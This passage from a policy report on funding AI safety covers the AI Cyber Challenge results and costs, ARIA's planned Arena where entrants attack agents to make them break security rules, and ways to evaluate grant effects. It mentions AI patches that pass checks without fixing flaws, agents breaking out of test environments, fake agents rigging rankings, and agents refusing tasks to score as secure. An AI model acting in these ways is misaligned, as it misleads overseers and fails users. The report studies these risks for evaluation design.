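The three rehearsals before the final used separate tasks under similar conditions. After each one, DARPA gave every team the data from that team's system so that the team could fix problems. The organisers also used the rehearsals to test their own equipment and procedures.

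Many systems still broke down in the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first but stopped scoring about halfway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was Wireshark, a network analysis program that needed about a terabyte of disk space once a system had prepared it for testing. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches and came sixth. Even the winner's system failed on every task from one Java program without detecting the problem.

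Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept working throughout. A hospital would value that reliability, but a funder deciding which method to support next could easily misread the ranking, because a low score might result from a weak method or from a technical failure such as a full disk.

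To reduce this problem, a future contest should hold at least one rehearsal that lasts as long as the final and includes a program as large as the final's largest. It could also let teams restart a crashed system, as a real operator would, in return for a fixed penalty. The organisers should require full logs, because the finalists chose which records to upload and nobody can now be sure why some systems stopped.

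### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA has published two sets of results. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* used a total of 70 planted flaws in the final, which DARPA believed was correct at the announcement. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, according to an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | First announced | Corrected |
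|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

Teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found, but the corrected release also mistakenly gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched. In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, but the tasks were different, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

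These are combined results for seven systems, and anyone who installs just one of them should expect it to find less.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Their count may be higher because it includes flaws that reviewers confirmed after DARPA's announcement. Finding these flaws is stronger evidence of practical value than finding planted ones, because the organisers did not choose how hard they were to find.

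Automatic tests can't fully judge a patch. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on it, without fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The more accurate contest systems still got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, which would leave volunteer maintainers with a lot of checking.

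### What the $152 leaves out

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the bounties companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. According to its presentation, the seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models during the final, and DARPA divided this by the number of successes to get the $152. A success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle, so one flaw that a system fully dealt with might count as four successes.

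The number of successes also looks too high. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but even a last-minute success earns a minimum number of points, so the teams' scores mean that fewer than 800 can have earned any. DARPA probably counted correct duplicates, which earned nothing. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost would be at least $450 per success.

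A buyer would care more about the cost of each repaired flaw. The teams patched 43 planted flaws and 12 real ones, at an average cost of about $6,500 each. This overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were searching the same code, but it better reflects what the spending in the final achieved.

Neither figure includes the two years teams spent building their systems, the organisers' work preparing the software, or the experts who checked the results. They also leave out the prizes, which totalled more than $29 million over the whole contest, according to DARPA (2025). A government deciding whether to hold a similar contest has to include development costs, although it is fair to exclude them when estimating the cost of running a finished system.

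### After the final

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA also set up a public archive with the tasks, the contest's infrastructure and a benchmark for comparing AI models, so anyone can rerun the test on a newer system, which few prize contests allow.

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got their technology into software that matters to critical infrastructure, including hospital systems.

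Zhang and colleagues describe several obstacles to everyday use of the contest systems. The systems run on large groups of rented computers and had budgets of hundreds of dollars or more per task, while many developers need something cheap that works on one machine. Open-source projects also have to pay for AI models, connect the system to their existing tools and decide who will review its patches.

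The follow-on prizes were less than 5% of the total prize money and went to the teams, although the people who receive the patches do much of the remaining work. A joint fund could instead pay some of the money to hospitals and software maintainers to install a system and review its work for a year. It should also recruit them before the final, so that the tasks match their computers and staff.

### Did the contest still matter in 2026?

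A sceptic could argue that the contest paid for something that was about to arrive anyway, because general-purpose AI models improved so quickly. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this. Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws, using about $120 of AI model time. Basic fuzzing, which bombards a program with automatically varied inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the flaws. They think a system that did just these two things reliably would have finished in the top three.

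That test was easier than the contest. The coding agent received the crashing inputs, had three attempts at each flaw and didn't have to manage dozens of tasks at once. The contest systems also patched 16 flaws that neither of the simpler agents could patch. Six of the contest systems each found at least seven flaws that basic fuzzing missed. So the teams had made real advances by 2025, although about half of the test did not require them.

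Newer models have reduced the value of those advances. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of striking progress in early 2026. They argue that the teams' methods for combining AI models with conventional testing tools are still useful, because models produce false information and their output varies between runs. They may be right, but many of them built those systems and so have an interest in defending them.

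The tasks, the scoring software and the experience of running the contest will probably outlast the competing systems, so a government planning a two-year contest should treat the test as one of the main products and budget for keeping it up to date. It should also enter a plain commercial agent in every round, so that it can see whether the best team barely beats that agent before paying for the final.

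### Handling dual-use risk

A system that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The organisers favoured defence by giving three times as many points for patching a flaw as for proving that one existed. They also restricted the systems' internet access during the final and planted flaws only in private copies of the software.

Kudu Dynamics and two partner organisations privately reported the real flaws to each program's maintainers and advised them on repairs. They keep the details secret until a fix is out or a standard 90-day period ends. Zhang and colleagues also left those details out of their paper.

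The open-source release is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could adapt the systems to attack software, but argue that defenders gain more because the systems also repair flaws. The contest's results weaken that argument a little, since the teams patched only 12 of the 25 real flaws they found. Defenders also have to get everyone to install a correct patch, whereas criminals need only find a flaw.

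The release probably adds less risk now that commercial models can do much of the same work. A joint fund running a new contest could still release the repair tools immediately and give the flaw-finding tools to software maintainers a few months before everyone else. It would have to put this in the rules before teams enter, because some companies will take part only if they know what they must give away.

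### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and its Arena

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the planted flaws stayed the same whatever the systems did. AI agents that deal with other people's agents face a harder test, because an opponent can learn from failed attempts and try again. ARIA, the only government backer of the multi-agent safety call, is building a contest for agents facing such opponents.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme to help agents deal with each other safely when neither can assume the other is honest. Its three tracks pay for fundamental research, open-source tools, and the Arena, a public contest that tests what the other two tracks produce. ARIA set aside about £10 million over three years for a partner to build and run the Arena. Britain funds the programme alone, but anyone in the world will be able to enter the contest.

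In each Arena challenge, several agents receive a task and some security rules. For example, an agent might have to agree a delivery date with a supplier's agent without revealing how much its owner is willing to pay. Other entrants attack the agents and score by making them break their rules. ARIA plans to enter its own agent and attack team as a baseline.

| | AI Cyber Challenge final | The Arena as planned |
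|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Seven finalists | Anyone |
| What the agents face | Flaws in software | Other agents, some of them hostile |
| Timing | One scored round | Continuous, with results recorded every quarter |
| Prizes | $8.5 million for the top three | £250,000 a quarter, shared between challenges, and £1 million for each season |
| Computing budgets | The same for every team | No promise of equal budgets |

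ARIA calls the quarterly prize a tentative plan. Small, regular prizes suit a field that changes this fast, since ARIA can add or drop challenges every quarter. They also fit the evidence from Victorian farm machinery contests, where more prizes attracted more entrants but bigger prizes did not. Unless entrants have equal budgets, though, a large company could win by using a more expensive model. ARIA may reward cheaper agents in some challenges, which would reduce that advantage.

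#### Scoring usefulness and security together

ARIA wants to score agents on both utility (whether they finish the task) and security (whether they keep to the rules), and to show the two scores on one chart. Both scores are needed because an agent that refuses to talk to anyone would never leak a secret but would be useless. To award a single prize, ARIA will still have to combine the scores, and how it does so can affect who wins.

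| Agent | Tasks finished | Sessions with no rule broken | Average of the two | Sessions with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Careless | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 37% |
| Careful | 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 68% |

In this invented example, a simple average gives the silent agent half marks for doing nothing. It would score zero if ARIA counted only the sessions in which an agent finishes its task and follows every rule. That measure also avoids the problem with AgentHarm, where a weak model can look safe because it fails at everything. But it treats all broken rules alike, so ARIA would need a separate limit for serious ones, such as giving away a bank password.

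Scores will be hard to compare over time. If an agent's security score falls from 95% to 80% in a year, the attackers may have improved while the agent stayed the same. ARIA could solve this by testing every agent against a fixed version of its own attackers as well as the current attackers.

An open contest is also easier to rig. A team could enter twenty fake agents that cooperate with its real one and push it up the rankings. ARIA lists this among the threats its partner must deal with, along with agents that break out of the test environment and entrants who steal one another's methods. Because the record is quarterly, attackers who discover a new trick in January might keep it until the end of March so that nobody has time to build a defence. ARIA could discourage this by paying more for attacks reported early, much as the AI Cyber Challenge did for early patches.

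#### Safety rules and current status

ARIA plans a Safety Oversight Committee to give independent opinions on issues such as how to disclose new attacks and whether a challenge might teach agents something dangerous. It has not said that the committee could stop a challenge. ARIA also wants to publish results, including transcripts, "at some point". As with grant-funded research, it could publish scores immediately and withhold transcripts of successful attacks until developers have had time to respond.

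Later challenges may involve robots or other machines. ARIA (2026) confirmed to applicants that some of the Arena's tests will be partly physical. Mistakes in physical tests could injure someone, so those challenges will need stage gates like those described for the benefits adviser, starting with simulations.

The plan was to build a prototype in May and June 2026, test it with real users over the summer and launch it in October. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tool-building projects and mentions two theory teams, with further grants every quarter. One Cambridge team is putting watermarks into robots' movements, and another project is designing rules for how agents interact. ARIA writes there that agents "will compete" in the Arena, but gives no results and doesn't name the partner running it. So far, the Arena offers a joint fund some useful design ideas, but no evidence that they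 work.

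## Measuring whether the fund made a difference

A fund can't observe its additionality directly, because no team both gets a grant and goes without one. It has to find other teams whose results show what the winners would probably have done without the money.

### Why counting results isn't enough

Suppose 60 funded teams publish 120 papers on agent safety in two years. If the 41 shortlisted teams that the fund turned down publish 70 papers, they average 1.7 each, compared with the winners' 2. The grants may then have added about 18 papers rather than 120. Even 18 could be an overestimate, because the panel was trying to choose the better teams, which might have published more even without the grants.

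Counting patents has the same problem, since a company may use a grant to patent something it would have invented anyway. Asking grantees is no better, because they have a reason to praise the fund and the ones who failed may not answer. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, tried to survey the winners of 1,077 small-business grants from the Department of Energy. They could not reach the lead researcher at the listed company for 583 of the grants, and received only 269 replies. Some of the missing companies had probably closed.

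Applicants' assurances that the work would not go ahead without the grant, such as those the Challenge Fund asks for, are weak evidence too, because anyone who wants the money has a reason to say this.

### Comparing teams near the funding line

Regression discontinuity estimates a fund's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off score. It works like this:

1. Reviewers score every proposal before anyone knows exactly where the funding line will fall.
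2. The budget sets the line, and every proposal above it gets a grant.
3. The fund follows winners and losers for several years and measures the same outcomes for both.
4. An evaluator plots the outcomes against the scores, fits one line to the losers and another to the winners, and measures the jump between them at the cut-off.

For example, suppose the cut-off score is 70, winners average 80 and losers average 60. Two years later, 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers have built a safety tool that somebody else uses, a gap of 40 percentage points. Within each group, the success rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of score. At the cut-off, a winner would therefore have a 55% chance of success and a loser a 45% chance. The grant added 10 percentage points, and the other 30 came from choosing stronger teams.

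Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line fails if a reviewer can push a favourite over it. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Opening up Military Innovation*, a study of small-business grants from the US Air Force. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and 81% of applicants had at least one sub-score that would have fitted the other side of the line, so no single evaluator could easily decide who won. Companies on either side were also similar on 11 characteristics measured before the award. To be evaluated, a fund has to keep its rejected applications; this study had no scores for several earlier years because someone had accidentally destroyed the records in 2016.

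Many funds don't follow their own rankings exactly, so the chance of winning may jump from 20% to 80% at the cut-off rather than from 0% to 100%. A "fuzzy" version of the method accounts for this smaller jump. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) used this version and found that grants substantially increased publications, but increased patents only in technology. A joint fund like the Alignment Project, where each backer could apply its own criteria after the shared review, would probably need the fuzzy version and a separate cut-off for each backer.

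The result applies only to projects near the funding cutoff. Governments can use it to judge whether a slightly bigger fund would be worthwhile, but not whether the top-ranked teams needed the money.

### Drawing lots

If a fund chooses among the good proposals by lottery and follows both the winners and the losers, an evaluator can estimate the average effect of funding across all the projects in the draw. Because chance alone decides who wins, the two groups should be similar on average in ambition, talent and everything else that reviewers can't see. The estimated effect is the winners' average result minus the losers'.

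*Scientific Grant Funding*, a working paper on the design of grant programmes, argues that randomised trials could improve these programmes and help justify keeping them. Few funders have been willing to run one. The strongest evidence on public grants therefore comes from comparing applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it, and none of this evidence is about AI agents.

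### What grants did for companies

Three studies compare companies on either side of a funding cutoff. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) covers small-business grants from the US Department of Energy. A study by Howell and colleagues covers the Air Force version of the same programme. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) covers the SME Instrument, an EU fund for small and medium-sized companies.

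| | Department of Energy | Air Force | SME Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 4,500 companies, 1995–2013 | 2,283 companies with no earlier award, 2017–2019 | 14,904 applications and 719 grants, 2014–2017 |
| Size of grant | Up to $150,000, then up to $1 million | About $50,000 in open calls, $150,000 in narrow ones | €0.5 million to €2.5 million in most fields |
| Later private investment | Chance of venture capital rose from 10% to 19% after a first award | Chance of venture capital rose 12 points in open calls, with no gain in narrow ones | Chance of private equity more than doubled |
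| Patents | Rose by at least 30% after a first award, weighted by citations | Chance of a patent rose 8.9 points in open calls, with no gain in narrow ones | Rose by 15% to 31%, weighted by citations |
| Joint fund? | No | No | Yes, with companies from more than 40 countries |

#### First and second awards

The Department of Energy's first award pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for the second, which pays for two years of further development. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) estimates that a first award left companies with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would otherwise have had. The size of the effect on patents is much less certain. The National Academies summarise the 2017 article as finding an increase of "at least 30%", while Howell's 2019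 report puts it at about 250%.

The second award had no statistically significant effect on jobs, wages or revenue, although it was almost seven times as large as the first. The 2019 report does find that it doubled patents, weighted by citations. But too few companies competed for second awards to compare those just above and just below the funding line, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. That would overstate the grant's effect if the winners were better companies to begin with.

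NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research, offers an explanation. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply for a second award, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules required companies to keep the same business strategy and excluded those mostly owned by investors. Many of the most promising companies had therefore left before the larger grants were available.

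Repeat winners also gained less, with each earlier award reducing a new award's effect on patents by about 20%. According to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, Howell concluded that more small, one-off grants to young companies might produce more innovation than fewer large grants that go repeatedly to the same companies.

This is a warning for tiered funds, which save most of their money for later stages. A fund for agents should let teams change their plans between stages, and ask teams that don't return why they left. But the comparison with energy start-ups is limited, because a first grant seems to have helped those companies build a prototype that convinced investors. A university group studying collusion between agents has no product to show investors, and may need a second public grant because nobody else will pay.

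#### Open and narrow calls

In its narrow calls, the Air Force asked for specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. Winning an open call raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. Winning a narrow call did not raise this chance, but it made the company more likely to win further small-business grants.

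Open calls attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, but Howell and colleagues have two good reasons to think this doesn't explain all of the difference. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to narrow calls, and awards from narrow calls increased patenting more when the call was less specific.

For agents, this favours calls that name the harm but not the method. For example, a call for "ways to stop a benefits agent from filing a wrong claim" tells applicants what matters and leaves them free to propose methods the fund hadn't considered, while a call for "a filter that finds hidden instructions in scanned payslips" comes closer to prescribing the method.

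Still, the Air Force could buy whatever it liked, and companies had a chance of winning much larger contracts. The weapons company Anduril won its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in later contracts by 2023. Most safety researchers have no such buyer. A fund that ran an open call on AI safety would also have to screen out capability work relabelled as safety work.

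#### Money and quality labels

The SME Instrument is the most relevant of the three programmes to a joint fund, because companies from many countries competed in the same rankings for the same budget. Winners grew faster and were less likely to fail. The effects were larger for younger and smaller companies and in less developed regions. They were also larger in countries where credit was harder to get (Public Policy Institute, 2025). A joint fund might therefore achieve more per euro in its poorer member countries, even if its richer members submit more of the top proposals.

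Companies that reviewers judged worthy of funding, but that went unfunded because the budget ran out, received a "Seal of Excellence" to show to investors. Santoleri and colleagues found that the seal did not improve their performance. This weakens the earlier suggestion, based on Victorian medals, that a trusted certificate could be very valuable to makers of agents. But a medal showed farmers that a machine had won a field trial, whereas the seal went to roughly 36% of applicants and was awarded for a plan rather than a working product.

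In the three programmes, what the money was for and who applied seem to have mattered more than the amount, and the results do not point to one best grant size. In Europe, grants averaging €1.6 million worked, but separate €50,000 grants for early feasibility studies did not affect companies' performance. In the United States, first awards of $50,000 and $150,000 worked, but the Department of Energy's $1 million awards did little.

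All three studies measure companies' success. A company that sold an unsafe agent could still do well on every measure in the table by raising venture capital, filing patents and hiring staff.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

Comparing winners with losers also misses much of the value of research. If a funded team publishes a good way to catch hijacked agents, the losing teams can use it to improve their own work. That narrows the gap between the two groups, so the grant looks less useful than it was. This matters a lot for a joint fund, because its main purpose is to pay for things everyone can use.

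Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by comparing areas of research instead of applicants. They divided the NIH's medical research grants by disease, scientific approach and year. Near the funding line, some areas get more money than others by luck. If eight applications in one area fall close to the line, about four would be expected to get funding. If six do, that area has two extra grants. They then looked for patents by drug and biotechnology companies that cited the resulting papers. They also looked for patents on related subjects, to check that public research was not just replacing private research.

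An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an evaluator who looked only at the intended disease would have missed them.

A fund for agents should therefore look for uses of its research in places it did not plan for, such as a method from a benefits project that ends up in hospital software. It can't easily copy the rest of the study. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres and about 180 standing review committees, so evaluators can compare thousands of small chance differences in funding, while a new fund with one panel has very few. Patents are also a better measure for drugs than for AI, because drug companies rely on them to profit from research, while an AI company can adopt a safety test from a published paper without patenting anything.

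### Does money change what researchers study?

The Alignment Project invited applications from people in fields that had never addressed AI alignment. Its additionality depends partly on whether a grant can get these people to start working on alignment and continue.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH calls that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic. He measured how close each call was to scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. He then estimated how much funding it takes for scientists to change direction, based on how they traded off the money on offer against the distance from their earlier work. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a 30% change takes roughly $4 million in expected funding for one scientist. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*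 (2020), closeness to earlier work influenced the decision to apply far more than the size of the budget did.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. But he found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

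Later studies disagree about how much targeted money moves people:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on Research Institute (RoRI), Norway and Switzerland | Researchers with targeted grants and researchers with open ones | No clear evidence of larger or more abrupt changes of topic with targeted grants |
| Mancuso and Broström, Sweden | Winners, rejected applicants and similar people who did not apply | Winners and rejected applicants moved towards the call at a similar rate, and both moved more than non-applicants |
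| Popp and colleagues, US clean energy | Winners and matched scientists | Winners moved closer to the grant's topic, most of all with grants from ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract newcomers |

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, suggest that these results could be reconciled if applicants had already decided to move into the funded field, or if writing a proposal drew them in. In that case, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, may be attributing some of the effect of applying to the money, unless their matched scientists had also applied. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers only publications, and RoRI warns that targeted programmes vary widely and may also affect other outcomes, such as patents and contracts.

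The Swedish result is encouraging for agent safety, but it also makes a fund's effect harder to measure. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and some of those teams may now be working on alignment anyway. An evaluator who compared funded teams only with rejected ones could therefore find no change in research direction, even if the call had led hundreds of people to work on alignment. The evaluation also needs a third group of similar researchers who never applied.

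The NIH price may also be too high for AI. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of retraining, while an economist can start modelling agents with a laptop and a good collaborator. But *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that research may have less impact when funding moves teams away from what they know, and recommends funding people who already work in the area. A new field has few such people, so a fund could pair newcomers with them.

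### The evidence on AI safety funds

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published causal evaluation of any public fund for AI safety or AI agents. The best monitoring data are the AI Security Institute's counts of applications and awards for the Alignment Project and the Systemic Safety Grants. They show that many researchers want money for safety work, but not how much of the funded work would have happened anyway.

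Private programmes have been no better at measuring their effects. At least $70 million has gone into schemes that train people to work on AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 such schemes, found that none had published results for a comparison group. Those that considered what would have happened without the scheme just asked their participants.

The Alignment Project announced its winners only in February 2026, so it is too early to expect final results. The Air Force study followed companies for at least 37 months after the last award. But the institute could start an evaluation now. It knows which 41 of the 101 shortlisted teams did not get funding, and if it kept the scores, it could ask those teams for the same information it asks of its grantees.

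### An evaluation for 101 projects and 60 awards

Suppose a new joint fund has a shortlist of the same size, and reviewers consider all 101 projects safe and good enough to fund. It could build the evaluation into the competition:

1. Before the draw, record each team's earlier work, and make it a condition of applying that teams report their results for three years, whether they win or lose.
2. Publish one main outcome and the date for measuring it, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result later.
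3. Draw 60 winners at random.
4. Pay each losing team £1,000 for its reports, so that it has a reason to reply.
5. Remove names and funding acknowledgements from the results, and ask independent experts to score them.

The payments would cost £41,000. If experts spend two days on each project at £400 a day, that adds about £81,000. The total is less than 0.5% of a £27 million fund.

#### How small an effect could it detect?

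Even if the grants did nothing, one group would do slightly better by luck. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking such luck for an effect. They also want an 80% chance of noticing a real effect, which they call 80% power. On a bell curve, these two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. The smallest effect that the evaluation can reliably detect is then

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 2.80 × 0.203 ≈ 0.57 standard deviations.

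The standard deviation measures how widely results vary between teams. If it is 10 points for the experts' scores, the grants have to raise the average score by 5.7 points. An average winning team would then score higher than about 72% of the losing teams.

That is a large effect, but pooling several rounds makes smaller ones detectable. The smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so having four times as many projects halves it.

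| Projects in the draw | Winners | Losers | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | If 30% of losers succeed, winners must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last ten places, drawn from 40 projects | 10 | 30 | 1.02 | 78% |
| One full round | 60 | 41 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Three rounds | 180 | 123 | 0.33 | 46% |
| Five rounds | 300 | 205 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Five rounds in each of three countries | 900 | 615 | 0.15 | 37% |

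Detecting the rise in venture capital that Howell found, from 10% to 19%, would take about five rounds of this size. A country running one round a year would need five years, plus time to follow the last winners. Five countries running similar rounds in the same year could have the answer four years sooner. They would need to ask the same questions and define success in the same way, but they would not have to pool their grant money. The evaluator should compare winners and losers within each draw before averaging across draws, because one country's applicants may be stronger than another's.

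Good records of teams' work from before the draw also make smaller effects detectable. If that earlier work predicts half of the variation in teams' results, adjusting for it reduces the smallest detectable effect in one round from 0.57 to 0.40.

Ministers may refuse to allocate a whole fund by lottery. The first row of the table shows how much precision they lose if only the last ten places are drawn by lot, as in the partial lottery described earlier. Regression discontinuity on all 101 projects would do only slightly better. The smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.93 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. Winning is so closely tied to scoring well that the evaluator needs many more projects to separate their effects.

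With so few projects, a result of "no significant effect" would mean very little. The fund should publish the range of effects consistent with the data, so that nobody reads an inconclusive evaluation as proof of failure.

Some losing teams will also find money elsewhere. If a grant raises a team's score by 10 points, and 40% of the losers get an equally good grant from a private donor, the winners will lead by only 6 points on average. That gap measures what the government's own fund added, but it understates how much a safety grant helps a team that would otherwise have none.

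### What to measure

An evaluation depends on choosing a good outcome to measure, and for research one useful measure is whether somebody outside the team relies on the result. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, which covers 18 proposals for AI safety funding that were open in July 2026, uses a strict version that counts a tool only if a leading AI company or a government safety institute documents its use in an official evaluation of a model. Citations and attention on social media don't count. It also considers each proposal with no donation, a partial donation and the full amount. A fund could do something similar by asking independent forecasters how likely each shortlisted project is to succeed without its grant.

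Teams will aim at whatever the fund measures, and most measures have a cheap way to score well.

| Outcome | How a team could game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A company or safety institute uses the tool | A friendly company runs it once and mentions it in a report | Count only uses that changed a decision, and exclude the fund's backers |
| Fewer attacks on an agent succeed | The agent refuses most tasks, or the team trains it on the known attacks | Use secret attacks, and count only sessions in which the agent also finishes the task |
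| Fewer serious mistakes per 1,000 real claims | The team sends difficult claims to a person and leaves them out of the count | Count every claimant who starts, and have outsiders check a random sample |
| Another team can reproduce the finding | Researchers choose safe, obvious questions | Have experts rate the importance of the question before the work starts |
| Eligible people receive the right benefits on time | The team recruits claimants with simple cases | Let the benefits office choose claimants at random |
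| Claimants spend less time on forms | The work moves to caseworkers or relatives | Measure everybody's time |
| Blind users complete as many claims as others | The service gets worse for everyone else | Report the completion rate for each group as well as the gap |

Counting the incidents each team reports is a poor way to compare projects, because the most honest team could look the most dangerous. A better way is to have outsiders check the same number of randomly chosen cases from each project for incidents.

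Applications have a great advantage over research because a fund can draw lots among users as well as among projects. To test the minority-language benefits adviser, a benefits office could choose 2,000 willing claimants, give a random half of them the agent immediately and let the rest use it six months later. The trial could detect an effect as small as about 0.13 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the smallest effect the 101-project evaluation could detect. Everyone would eventually get the agent, and the office would learn whether it helped claimants receive more of the money they were owed. The office should run the trial only after the agent has passed the safety tests for its stage, and stop early if the people using the agent start losing benefits.
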